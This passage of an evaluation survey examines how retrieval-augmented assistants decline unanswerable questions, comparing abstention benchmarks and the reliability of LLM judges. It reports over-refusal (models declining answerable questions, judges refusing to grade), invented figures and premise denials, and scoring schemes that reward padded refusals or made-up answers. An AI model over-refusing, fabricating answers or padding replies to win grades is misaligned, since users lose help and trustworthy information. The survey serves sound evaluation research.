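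| Collection | Prompt | Correct answers | Acceptable replies to unanswerable requests | Joint score as published | Joint score recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Default | 88.0% | 53.2% | 77.56 | 77.6 |
| TriviaQA | Describes each problem | 88.4% | 84.3% | 87.20 | 87.2 |
| TriviaQA | Context only | 74.8% | 83.0% | 77.26 | 77.3 |
| MuSiQue | Default | 49.0% | 61.7% | 62.78 | 52.8 |
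| MuSiQue | Describes each problem | 44.0% | 85.8% | 86.54 | 56.5 |
| MuSiQue | Context only | 16.0% | 88.0% | 37.60 | 37.6 |

A prompt describing the problems raised the rate of acceptable replies on TriviaQA by 31 points without reducing correct answers, but on MuSiQue it lowered correctness by five points. The prompt closely resembles the marking criteria, which must have helped, but an operator could use the same prompt in a real product.

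Two of the published joint scores don't match the component scores. Recomputed with the 0.7 and 0.3 weights, the joint scores for the first two MuSiQue prompts are 52.8 and 56.5 rather than 62.78 and 86.54. The better prompt therefore gained about 4 points, compared with about 24 in the published scores.

With the context-only prompt, correctness on MuSiQue fell from 49% to 16%, and the assistant answered only a quarter of the answerable questions. If the search returned insufficient passages as often as Joren and colleagues found in their sample, up to 55 of the 75 refusals per hundred answerable questions were correct for the passages supplied, and at least 20 were over-refusals. This estimate is rough because the two teams used different search methods, and UAEval4RAG doesn't label whether the passages were sufficient, so its data can't confirm the split. An operator who saw only the 16%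 wouldn't know whether to loosen the prompt or improve the search.

### Questions a document almost answers

In *ELOQ*, Zhiyuan Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025) make out-of-scope questions by having a language model invent facts. (Xiangyu Peng, a different researcher, led the work on UAEval4RAG.) They collected 2,000 news articles from January to September 2024 and kept roughly the first 300 words of each. GPT-4o-mini lists an article's main claims. The software hides a third of them and asks the model to fill the gaps without seeing the article, then repeats this with other claims over several rounds. The invented claims usually sound plausible in the story. The model discards any that the article supports, turns each of the rest into a question, and discards any question that the article answers.

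This produced about 10,200 out-of-scope questions and about 9,000 that the articles answer. People checked 216 questions and found that 94.9% had the right label. The table shows how often four of the models made clear that the article didn't answer an out-of-scope question.

| Model | Basic prompt | With two examples | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
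| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.9% | 82.6% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0% | 82.0% | 92.0% |

Zhiyuan Peng and colleagues credit the larger models' reasoning ability for their gains in the last column. But the step-by-step prompt also includes an instruction, missing from the basic prompt, to state explicitly when the document doesn't contain the answer. That instruction alone might account for much of the improvement. The table also covers only out-of-scope questions, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

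ELOQ labels a question out of scope if the article it was based on doesn't answer it, without checking the other 1,999 articles. When the researchers searched all the articles, the best of five search methods ranked the original article first for only 56% of the out-of-scope questions, and some of the articles ranked above it may contain the answer. This doesn't affect their own test, where the model sees only the original article. But if an operator loaded all 2,000 articles into a RAG system and kept the labels, any correct answers drawn from the other articles would count as missed refusals.

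The researchers chose articles newer than most of the models' training data so that the models couldn't answer from memory. But a new article can still prompt a question about old events. One question, paired with a 2024 injury report, is about why the Minnesota Vikings picked Justin Jefferson in the 2020 draft.

### Taking the answer out of the collection

*Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) creates gaps in a knowledge base instead of searching for existing ones. Its software splits an operator's documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each. It filters out pairs that resemble each other, so that ideally no pair answers another's question. It then removes one pair at a time and tests the assistant on that pair's question with only the remaining pairs available. The label "unanswerable" is fairly reliable because the software has deleted the answer, but it might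 still be possible to infer the answer from the remaining pairs despite the filters.

The questions are realistic because they are about topics in the operator's documents. The test also covers failed searches, which look the same to the assistant as missing documents.

The researchers used this method to build PolicyBench from four sets of Singapore government material: immigration services (135 questions), the pension system (112), driver education (55) and health insurance (29). They tested GPT-4o with several prompts and ways of supplying context. The last column below is calculated from the other two figures.

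| Prompt | Context supplied | Declined | Answers at least partly correct | Mostly wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 1.8% | 24.0% | 75 |
| Basic | All remaining pairs | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54 |
| Basic | Five closest pairs | 40.2% | 29.8% | 42 |
| Conservative | All remaining pairs | 49.2% | 25.0% | 38 |
| Conservative | Five closest pairs | 60.7% | 33.1% | 26 |

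The basic prompt tells the model to cite its sources and to indicate when it finds nothing relevant. When given no context, the model hardly ever indicated that it had found nothing. The conservative prompt tells it to rely strictly on the context and abstain if the information isn't there. Even with this prompt, the model gave mostly wrong answers about government policy to about a quarter of all questions.

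GPT-4o declined less often when it received everything that remained in the collection than when it received only five pairs. Supplying everything rules out a failed search, but perhaps a longer text contains more that looks like an answer. An operator who puts a whole handbook in the prompt to avoid search errors should therefore check whether the assistant more often answers questions it should decline.

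PolicyBench contains only questions whose answers are missing from the knowledge base, so it can't measure over-refusal. A developer could run each question again with its pair restored to the knowledge base, to check whether the conservative prompt also makes the assistant decline questions it could answer.

### Gaps in a company's documents

In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with 491 real queries in Chinese, mostly from companies' logs, in areas such as energy, medicine and law. They built 983 test items from these, of which 227 test what they call knowledge gaps. Only 12 of the 227 occurred naturally, and the researchers constructed the other 215 because gaps were rare in the logs.

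In a knowledge gap, the retrieved documents are on the right topic but lack the evidence for an answer. This fits Joren's definition of insufficient context. The company's full collection may well contain the answer.

The best of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined in 42.7% of these cases, and Qwen3-30B-Instruct in only 6.6%. By contrast, the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied acceptably to at least 95% of UAEval4RAG's out-of-database questions. The test sets probably account for most of the difference. An EnterpriseRAG query has about eight requirements on average, on matters such as format, tone and citations, all of which encourage the model to produce the requested document.

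Reasoning helped more here than in the experiments on altered passages. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B declined 18.1 points more often than the standard version. Instructions helped less. Miao and colleagues compared items with and without rules for handling evidence, and found a significant difference in refusals for only two of the 13 models. They didn't assign the rules at random, so the two groups of items may differ in other ways.

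EnterpriseRAG's judge accepts "any form of response indicating inability to answer the question". If the search missed the slide deck with Northgate's research figure, all three of these replies would pass:

- "I do not know."
- "The passages I found don't include that figure."
- "Northgate doesn't disclose its research spending."

The second and third get the same mark, although the second is accurate and the third is false. The benchmark can show that models decline too rarely, but not whether they give the right reason when they decline.

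### How search affects abstention

Retrieval seems to make models decline less often. In the experiments of Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% of questions without retrieved passages and 18.6% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 84.1% to 52%, and GPT-4o only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Declining less often is useful when the passages contain the answer, but the models generally gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

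In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions. Half the questions have answers, while the rest can't be answered as written from any collection because they ask about unknown facts, rest on a false premise or leave out essential information.

On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are relative changes; the absolute changes are about 13 and 7 percentage points. Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Abstention fell by about 2.5 points on average across the other eight models, and for one of them, Kimi-K2, it rose by half a point. For most of these models,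 search raised accuracy far more than it lowered abstention.

The content of the retrieved documents made a much bigger difference. Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there wasn't one, for example by describing a problem as unsolved. On unanswerable questions, six models abstained only 16–20% of the time when all the documents seemed to support an answer, compared with 89–99% when all of them indicated there was none. Some of this difference may be because questions about famous unsolved problems are easier to recognise as unanswerable anyway.

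Documents of the second kind made up only 13–22% of what the search found, since people mostly write down what they know. A company's knowledge base is probably similar. Northgate's filings, for example, seldom list the figures it doesn't publish. An operator could add a page stating that Northgate doesn't break down research spending by month. The assistant would then have a basis for declining and a reason to give the user.

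The researchers tried something like this by adding ten artificial documents per question to the collection. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the search ranked the new documents too low. Adding examples of good abstentions to the prompt worked better. It raised the abstention rate from 50.2% to 63.4%, but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by 1.8 points.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect how often a model abstains. On the same final question, GPT-4o-mini abstained less often after a run of answerable questions, and about as often or slightly more often after a run of unanswerable ones. Most users of a working assistant will have had several good answers before they ask something it can't answer, so tests that put each question in a new conversation may overestimate how often the assistant will decline such questions in use.

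## How reliably graders recognise a good refusal

LLM judges produced most of the refusal rates in the previous sections, so the accuracy of those rates depends on how well the judges read the replies. A judge that can check a figure against a report may still be poor at grading a refusal, because a refusal has no figure to check.

### Checks against human labels

Peng and colleagues tested the judging in UAEval4RAG on 150 replies from a simple GPT-4 system. Three of them independently labelled each reply as acceptable or unacceptable, and also as an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification. They report agreement rates of 0.83 for acceptability and 0.76 for the three-way labels. GPT-4o's acceptability judgements matched their labels 84.0% of the time, DeepSeek-R1's 83.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 81.3%. The best and worst judges differ by only four replies, so the test doesn't show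 that any of them is better than the others.

If the agreement rates are plain percentages, as the name suggests, the judges agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which is about as much agreement as could be expected. If they are kappas, which correct for chance agreement, the judges agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other.

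An accuracy of 84% also doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose 100 of the 150 replies are acceptable, which makes the true acceptable ratio 67%. A judge with 84% accuracy makes 24 mistakes. The measured ratio would be 83% if all 24 were bad replies wrongly accepted, but 51% if all were good replies wrongly rejected. Anyone who relies on such a ratio therefore needs the judge's rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection.

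The sample is also small for six kinds of request with different criteria. An even split would give 25 replies of each kind, and an accuracy of 84% on 25 replies has a margin of error of about 14 points. A judge could be very good at out-of-database requests and much worse at requests for an unsupported format, where the criteria are stricter.

The FailSafeQA paper reports no human check of its judge, Qwen2.5-72B. Kamble and colleagues argue that grading is easier than answering, because the judge sees a reference answer and extracts averaging 1,300 tokens, while the models had to read reports averaging 24,600 tokens. This argument is good for answerable questions but weaker for refusals, where the judge must decide whether the reply identified the problem and gave useful advice.

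The paper doesn't specify what context the judge's prompt includes when the tested model received no report. If the prompt still includes the relevant extracts, the judge might well treat the reply "No document has come through" as false.

The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is also one of the 24 models tested, along with five other Qwen2.5 models, and the top-ranked model, Palmyra-Fin, is Writer's own. A judge may favour replies that resemble its own, so the Qwen scores could be too high. But Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.64 on Context Grounding, fifth of the six Qwen2.5 models, so any bias towards its own replies was not enough to rank it high among them.

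Grading errors matter more when scores are close. Palmyra-Fin's Context Grounding score is 0.80 and Qwen2.5-32B's is 0.79, a difference of about four replies out of 440, which a different judge could easily reverse. GPT-4o scores 0.47, about 145 replies behind Palmyra-Fin. Random grading errors can't explain a gap that large, though a systematic error might, for example if GPT-4o often used a wording that the judge wrongly failed. Writer's interest in the result is a reason for somebody else to repeat the test, though not evidence that the scores are wrong. The dataset, prompts and settings are public, so others can repeat it.

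### An audit of refusal scores

A more detailed look at how judges score refusals comes from a study of a different subject. Gulaya (2026), in *Beyond Recall*, tested whether a written profile of a person helps a model predict how that person would behave. The questions were about 14 historical figures who had written autobiographies. Five judges, all models from Anthropic or OpenAI, compared each prediction with a passage from the autobiography and rated it on this scale:

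| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 5 | Predicts the specific outcome |
| 4 | Gets the general direction right |
| 3 | Right domain, wrong outcome |
| 2 | Wrong prediction |
| 1 | Refuses, or is off-base |

The lowest level covers both an honest refusal and a reply about the wrong person. It is below the level for a wrong prediction, so a model that admits it has no evidence should score lower than one that guesses wrong. FailSafeQA's rubrics instead score an honest refusal above a wrong guess.

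After the study, Gulaya searched the replies about the less famous figures for phrases such as "no specific information" and found 192 refusals. Their average score was 1.27. About 83% scored between 1.0 and 1.5, as the scale requires, but 9.4% scored 2.0 or more, including 3.1% that scored 3.0 or more. The judges also differed in strictness, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 giving refusals an average of 1.14 and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 1.41.

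The judges disagreed most visibly over a question about how Mary Seacole, a nineteenth-century nurse, responded when a delirious patient mistook her for a relative. The model had a long list of facts about her and replied that none of them covered this situation. The five judges gave this reply 5, 3, 3, 2 and 1, for an average of 2.80. A refusal should have scored 1, and a 5 is plainly wrong because the reply predicted nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the 5 and may have been rewarding honesty, which isn't part of the scale. The average for this one reply is far from typical, but it shows that a judge can depart from a written scale when the scale gives honest refusals low scores.

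Gulaya suggests that graders give refusals too much credit for reciting related facts or naming what is missing. A follow-up test only partly supports this. Refusals by models given retrieved material scored about 0.2 points higher than refusals by models given none. But quoting that material made no measurable difference to the score, so the reason for the extra credit is unclear.

The style of a refusal may also affect its score. Refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.62, and those by Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 1.38. Sonnet's refusals tended to describe some plausible behaviour before declining to answer, and the judges seem to have given credit for the description. The two models didn't answer the same set of questions, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a benchmark could rank one assistant above another because its refusals are wordier.

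When the model received no information about the person, longer replies scored higher, with a correlation of 0.60. When it received the facts, the correlation almost disappeared. Gulaya attributes the difference to padding in the no-information replies, such as hedges, loosely related facts and offers to clarify the question. On a graded refusal scale, an explanation and a suggested next step also make a reply longer, so a judge that gives long refusals a 6 may be rewarding the help or just the length.

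The study's ordinary quality checks didn't reveal any of this. Gulaya gave the judges test replies with known correct scores: the true passage, a paraphrase of it, its first sentence, and the passage with padding. Haiku did well on all four, but none was a refusal. Overall agreement also looked good. Any two of the five judges ranked replies in much the same order, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.93. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several judges and ordered scores, was 0.659, just under the 0.667 that researchers often treat as a minimum. Refusals were only 7.5% of the main model's replies, so judges could disagree badly about them without much effect on either figure. Because no human rated the replies, the audit can show that the judges departed from the scale and from each other, but not what people would have preferred.

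### Metrics that misread refusals

Some automatic metrics penalise good refusals, and others reward bad ones. Ragas, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, has a metric called answer relevancy. A language model writes questions that the assistant's reply would answer, and the metric scores the reply by how similar these are to the user's question. If the model classes the reply as noncommittal, as it would with "I don't know", the score is zero.

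This makes sense for answerable questions, where an evasive reply is useless. But suppose a test has 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones, and every real answer scores 0.9. An assistant that answers the 80 and correctly declines the 20 averages 0.72. One that answers the 80 and makes up answers to the other 20 averages 0.90 if the made-up answers stay on topic, because the metric doesn't check whether they are true. A developer should therefore calculate answer relevancy only for the answerable questions.

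The opposite error, giving credit for a wrong refusal, can occur in tests of long-term memory, where an assistant answers questions about earlier conversations. One such test, LoCoMo, has a scorer based on F1, which measures word overlap between the reply and the reference answer. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the version of this scorer used to test the Eywa memory system can give credit for a refusal when the reference answer doesn't appear word for word in the retrieved text. This is useful for LoCoMo's adversarial questions, where declining is correct, but it can also reward an assistant for declining an answerable question when the retrieved text contains the evidence in different words.

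Joshi proposes a "refusal-aware F1" for answerable questions:

RA-F1 = F1 if the reply is an answer, 0 if it is a refusal

Suppose an assistant answers 60 of 100 answerable questions with an average F1 of 0.8 and declines the other 40. Its refusal-aware F1 is 0.48. If the original scorer gave full credit for 20 of the refusals, the score would be 0.68. These numbers are invented, and Joshi doesn't report how large the inflation was in practice.

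The repair depends on detecting refusals reliably, which was the original difficulty. Its printed formula also gives every refusal a zero, and only the accompanying text limits it to answerable questions. Anyone who copied the formula alone would fail every correct refusal on adversarial questions.

A refusal also scores zero when the search failed and the model was right to decline, so the score is a better measure of the whole system than of the model alone. Joshi keeps the retrieved text with each result so that a developer can check whether the search or the model failed, and recommends reporting refusal rates alongside accuracy.

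### Telling the judge what to expect

An evaluator must decide whether to tell the judge that the assistant should have declined. FailSafeQA does this by giving the judge the criteria for the condition it is grading. The criteria for a missing report describe a model that "correctly identifies that no context is provided".

This information helps because a judge without it must work out whether the question was answerable, and might make the same mistake as the assistant.

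A judge given the expected behaviour may read an ambiguous reply as that behaviour. For example, "The report discusses operating expenses in some detail" is not clearly an answer or a refusal. A judge might count it as a refusal if a refusal is expected, or as a poor answer if an answer is expected. Seeing the expected result could also make a judge stricter, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. If the label for the expected behaviour is wrong, the judge will probably repeat the error.

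An evaluator can measure how much the label, which states the expected behaviour, affects a judge's grades by having it grade the same replies with and without the label in the prompt. People would then read the replies whose grades change. It may be safer to give the judge only the reply and what the assistant saw, and have it record whether the reply declines and what reason it gives. Software would then compare that record with the label. This would keep the label from influencing the judge, although the judge could still misread a reply.

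A small grading bias matters most when systems have similar scores. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained models to abstain and tested them on 744 questions, some of them from AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that models should decline. A reply to an unanswerable question counts as a success if it is a "valid abstention". For Qwen3-4B, training on one example raised the share of valid abstentions from 47.0% to 86.1%, and no plausible grading bias would explain the whole gain. But the same model's overall score of 86.6% was only 0.6 points higher than that of a version trained on 672 unanswerable problems. That gap is four or five questions, so a few doubtful grades could change which method looks better.

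### Judges that decline to grade, or change their minds

Language-model judges sometimes decline to grade. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges on 880 items with human labels and recorded these refusals separately from replies that their software couldn't read. Only two judges declined, both when asked to choose the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19. Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of the time and gave an unreadable reply another 22.4% of the time, so almost half its replies were unusable. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 5.1% of the time. The subject may have triggered safety filters.

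An evaluator who drops the ungraded replies assumes that they would pass at the same rate as the rest. Suppose a judge grades 75 of 100 replies and passes 45, or 60% of those it graded. The true pass rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 45% to 70%, depending on the other 25. The ungraded replies are also unlikely to be a random sample. UAEval4RAG includes requests that are unsafe to fulfil, and a judge might refuse to grade the replies to those requests in particular. Counting each ungraded reply as a failure would be worse, because the assistant would lose marks for the judge's refusal.

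JudgeSense mainly tests whether a judge gives the same verdict when the instruction is worded differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the judge each item with two versions of the instruction, and sent each version twice to measure how often the verdict changed even when the wording didn't. When the judge rated the coherence of summaries on a five-point scale, rewording the instruction reduced exact agreement by 18 percentage points more than repeating it did. On true-or-false questions about facts, the difference was about 6 points.

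When JudgeSense reduced the five-point scale to two categories, 1 to 3 and 4 to 5, the loss shrank from 18 points to 7. Many of the changes had been small moves between neighbouring levels. This supports FailSafeQA's use of a pass mark, since its six-level scale has even more neighbouring levels to confuse. It also suggests caution in using the levels themselves to measure how helpful a refusal is. However, the judges in JudgeSense rated summaries rather than refusals, and a different dividing line would have removed a different share of the loss.

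A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. The best judge matched the experts' rounded rating for 45.2% of the summaries, while rating every summary 4 would have matched 34.8%. Tests of judges can also easily go wrong. An earlier version of JudgeSense, withdrawn after review, always listed the correct option first, so a judge that chose the first option every time looked perfect.

### How to validate a six-level scale

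Agreement on which replies pass is enough to validate a pass rate, but not the levels. Suppose people have agreed on a level for each of 200 replies to questions that should be declined, and a judge then grades the same replies. The figures below are invented.

| Human level | Replies | Judge gave the same level | Judge was on the same side of the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 38 | 40 |
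| 5 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 6 | 19 |
| 1 | 60 | 57 | 60 |
| All | 200 | 127 | 194 |

The judge agrees with people on whether a reply passes or fails 97% of the time (kappa 0.94). But it gives the right level to only 6 of the 30 replies at level 5 and 9 of the 30 at level 4. Its overall agreement on levels, 64%, is much higher than its agreement in the middle of the scale, because it is right 95% of the time at both ends. A developer could trust its pass rates, but not a finding that one assistant gives more helpful refusals than another.

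Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, so it treats a 3 graded as a 4 the same as a 5 graded as a 6. Both are one level out, but only the first error changes the headline score. The clearest way to report agreement is a full table of human levels against judge levels, with separate tables for missing and irrelevant context because their rubrics differ.

Such a table needs enough replies at every level. If the judge is right about 80% of the replies at some level, a sample of 30 gives a margin of error of about 14 points, and a sample of 100 gives about 8. A hundred replies for each of six levels and two conditions makes 1,200, which would take each person 20 hours at a minute per reply. That seems reasonable for a benchmark that companies may use to choose a model. A random sample could contain very few 2s or 5s, so the evaluator should sample replies from each level the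 judge assigned, then adjust for how common each level is before estimating overall error rates.

Real replies may not include the cases most likely to fool a judge, so the evaluator should also write some. Several would come straight from the gaps in FailSafeQA's rubrics:

- "I can't help with that", with no reason.
- "Northgate's 2017 report doesn't disclose research spending", when no report arrived.
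- "Your upload seems to have failed", when Southmoor's report is in the prompt.
- A bare refusal followed by three sentences of irrelevant detail about food companies.

The last reply should get the same level as it would without the padding. Before they can test the judge, the benchmark's designers must decide which level the first three should get and how to grade replies that both decline and answer. The evaluator can then reword the judge's instructions, try a judge from another company and count the replies that each judge leaves ungraded. Agreement between models, which RefusalBench required of its checkers, can't replace the human labels, because the models may make the same mistake.

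The human labels need checking first. At least two people should grade every reply without seeing each other's grades, the judge's grade or the name of the model that wrote it. The rubric describes levels 5 and 6 in almost the same way for missing context, so people may well fail to tell them apart. If so, no judge can be right about the difference, and the designers should merge the two levels or rewrite their descriptions.

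## Replies that decline and answer at the same time

Suppose Northgate's 2017 report has no figure for research spending, and the assistant replies, "The report doesn't cover this, but food companies of this size generally spend about $40 million." This reply declines and then answers anyway. If a grader labels it "declined", the score doesn't reflect the $40 million estimate, which the user may copy into a spreadsheet. Labeling it "answered" ignores the warning and treats the reply like one that states an invented figure as fact.

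Many judges can give each reply only one label. Li and Gu reproduce the judge's prompt from AbstentionBench, in which the judge must say whether a reply is an abstention using only "Yes" or "No". Setiawan made models choose "answer" or "abstain", but the required format also had a reasoning field, where a model that chose "abstain" could still mention the $40 million.

Wen and colleagues use the term partial abstention for replies that both abstain and answer, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." They score refusal from 0 (the system answers) to 1 (it abstains fully), with partial abstention in between. The score depends on how answerable the question is, how confident the model is, and how well the question and reply fit human values. Each of these factors is scored from 0 to 1. If any of them is 0, the system abstains fully. If all are 1, it answers.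 Otherwise the designer chooses how to combine them, for example with a weighted average or a threshold that reduces the result to either answering or abstaining.

This definition doesn't settle whether the Northgate reply is acceptable. If "answerable" means answerable from the report, the score is 0 and the assistant should decline outright. If it means answerable from anything the model knows, the score is higher and a partial answer may be acceptable.

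### Should a marked answer count against the assistant?

One reason to fail such replies is that an operator who tells the assistant to use only the document has ruled out general knowledge, with or without a warning. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test of models that answer from retrieved passages, found that models often made things up when general knowledge could answer an ambiguous question, although users expect answers based on the retrieved evidence. Another reason is that a user may copy the number and leave out the warning.

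Replies that decline and answer at the same time can be worth allowing because a bare refusal can withhold something useful. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) let models use both retrieved pages and their training knowledge, and expect them to decline only when neither supports an answer. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a user study of RAG replies, argues that the system should point out problems such as incomplete retrieval, because users see only the final text. Both a clearly marked answer and a plain refusal with a reason do this.

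DeclineCraft also shows how general knowledge can go wrong. Its 300 unanswerable questions are about Minecraft features that the game's wiki documented only after the test's documents were collected. One is how much protection copper horse armor gives, and the right answer is 4 armor points. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and "would provide 0 armor points", then gave the figure for gold. An assistant could similarly conclude from the missing line in Northgate's report that Northgate does no research.

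Thakur and colleagues call this a premise denial and don't count it as a correct abstention. Their LLM judge matched the majority of three human labelers on 96% of 70 replies, and most of the disagreements were about replies that abstained in one sentence and then denied the premise. When models had no retrieved pages, turning on step-by-step thinking significantly lowered correct abstention in 8 of 13 models, mostly because they denied the premise instead. Counting premise denials as abstentions changed the findings about thinking.

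Microsoft lets operators choose whether an assistant can draw on general knowledge. *Add knowledge to an agent*, a training page for its Copilot Studio software, advises turning general knowledge off if the assistant must answer only from supplied information. Microsoft warns that with the setting on, the assistant also answers questions unrelated to its domain. But Microsoft also recommends general knowledge for requests that the operator's written topics can't handle, and tells users to check the resulting answers.

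The strict policy suits financial filings, contracts and immigration advice, where a user may need to cite the document and a wrong figure can do harm. It also suits systems where software acts on the reply, because the software may ignore the warning. General knowledge, marked as such, is more useful in a study aid or a help desk for household products, where people mostly want an explanation and can easily check it. The content matters too, since a definition of operating expenses is much safer than an estimate of Northgate's budget, even in the same reply. If an operator permits general knowledge but worries about confusion, the assistant could decline first, then ask whether the user wants a general answer.

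### A comparison that depends on counting hedges

The extra material in a mixed reply can also come from the documents. In *MARO*, Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a question-answering system on 245 Korean regional policy reports. One question asked for the city of Cheongju's 2024 budget for an on-demand bus service. The system replied that the material didn't state the figure, then gave the city's general bus subsidies for 2019 and 2020. A user could easily mistake one of those for the answer. Turning off general knowledge wouldn't prevent this, because the subsidies are in the reports.

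Khoeurn and colleagues sort replies into three classes. A clean refusal declines without offering a substitute, a hedge admits the gap but still gives related or insufficient information, and an answer does not admit a gap. They compared MARO, which plans, searches, drafts and checks in several steps, with a basic RAG system that searches once and writes one reply. The basic system's prompt includes a set sentence to use when the passages lack the answer. They also tested versions of MARO with a guard, which replaces an answer with a fixed refusal if the sources support fewer than half of its claims.

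The test has 10 unanswerable questions and 90 answerable ones, and each system was run on all of them three times. The table gives total counts across the three runs. Its last two columns give informedness, calculated from those totals as the gap between the rates of declining on unanswerable and answerable questions. The guarded version shown also retrieves some extra passages.

| System | Unanswerable: refusal / hedge / answer | Answerable: refusal / hedge / answer | Informedness if hedges are refusals | Informedness if hedges are answers |
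|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARO | 0 / 24 / 6 | 0 / 2 / 268 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Basic RAG | 30 / 0 / 0 | 55 / 0 / 215 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| MARO with guard | 24 / 6 / 0 | 21 / 13 / 236 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

If hedges count as refusals, the guarded version leads and MARO is level with basic RAG, but if they count as answers, basic RAG leads and MARO scores zero. The gap between 0.87 and 0.80 could easily be chance because there were only 10 unanswerable questions. Chance can't explain MARO's drop from 0.79 to 0, which comes entirely from relabeling the same replies.

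Basic RAG refused every unanswerable question, but it also refused about a fifth of the answerable ones. In nearly half of those cases, the search had found at least one of the passages with the evidence, so the model seems to have been too quick to follow its instruction to refuse.

A simple rule labels a reply a clean refusal if it contains the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and is shorter than 400 characters. A reply that contains the phrase but is longer, or that contains one of seven other phrases about missing information, counts as a hedge. A refusal with detailed advice on where to look could therefore be labeled a hedge just because it is long, while a short reply that uses the set phrase and then guesses would count as clean. The rule matched people's verdicts on whether a reply refused in 67 of 80 cases, while the LLM judge's yes-or-no verdict matched them in 45. Nobody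 checked whether the rule correctly separates hedges from answers, and MARO's score depends on that distinction.

### Questions with several parts

Some replies should both decline and answer. Suppose a user asks for Northgate's revenue, research spending and number of employees, and the report gives all but the research spending. The assistant should answer two parts and decline the third. A single label can't distinguish this reply from one that declines a question and then guesses the answer.

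In a small pilot, Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, graded the answer to each part of a question separately. The pilot has five scenarios on immigration, international education and software tools, each with a three-part question. Each scenario has six versions, for 30 cases in total, and the material given to the model covers one, two or all three parts. Some versions include a trap. For example, the material states that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that dependants have the same entitlement, but not what the surcharge pays for. A model might wrongly answer that healthcare is free for the whole family.

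An LLM judge gives every part one of six verdicts:

| Does the material cover the part? | Verdict | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct answer | Answered from the material alone |
| Yes | Answer plus claim | Answered, but added something unsupported |
| Yes | Unnecessary withholding | Didn't answer |
| No | Correct withholding | Made no claim |
| No | Unsupported claim | Made a claim anyway |
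| Either | Refusal | Declined on safety or policy grounds |

Mohammadi is strict about mixed replies. A hedge doesn't cancel a claim, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as an unsupported claim. An added claim counts against the model even if it is true. But the model doesn't have to mention the missing information, since silence counts as correct withholding. This rule is generous, because a user who gets two answers to three questions may not know whether the assistant looked for the third.

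Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. When the prompt only supplied the material, Haiku made unsupported claims on 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama on 90%. Mohammadi then added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover a part, and the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Haiku still answered every covered part, but Llama now withheld answers to 7% of them.

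With the instruction in place, most of the remaining errors were overstatements. For example, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, and a model answered with an unqualified "no". The judge, also Haiku, found such overstatements in 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found them in 17% and 19% of the same replies. The choice of judge also changed how the models compared. Without the instruction, Haiku handled 10 percentage points more parts correctly than Llama according to the Haiku judge, but 2 points fewer according to Sonnet, which is too small a gap to be meaningful.

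Mohammadi labeled three samples of 30 parts by hand. In the last sample, these labels matched the Haiku judge's on 20 of 30 parts and the Sonnet judge's on 22, which is probably less agreement than people would have expected. Most disagreements were about whether a covered answer contained an added claim. One person wrote the cases, the rules and the human labels, both judges come from one company, and 30 cases is a small sample. The effect of the added sentence is large enough to be credible despite these limits, but the ranking of the two models is not reliable.

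### Labels that allow both

Lim and colleagues ask their judge whether the reply expresses that the question can't be answered or that the answer is uncertain and, separately, whether it gives a concrete answer. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, so there are four possible results.

| Abstained? | Attempted an answer? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | "The report doesn't give that figure." |
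| Yes | Yes | "The report doesn't give it, but it was about $40 million." |
| No | Yes | "It was $38 million." |
| No | No | "I can't help with that." |

The last row covers the bare refusal, which has no level in FailSafeQA's rubrics. The judge doesn't assess whether the answer is true or whether the assistant should have declined, so an evaluator can apply any policy afterwards.

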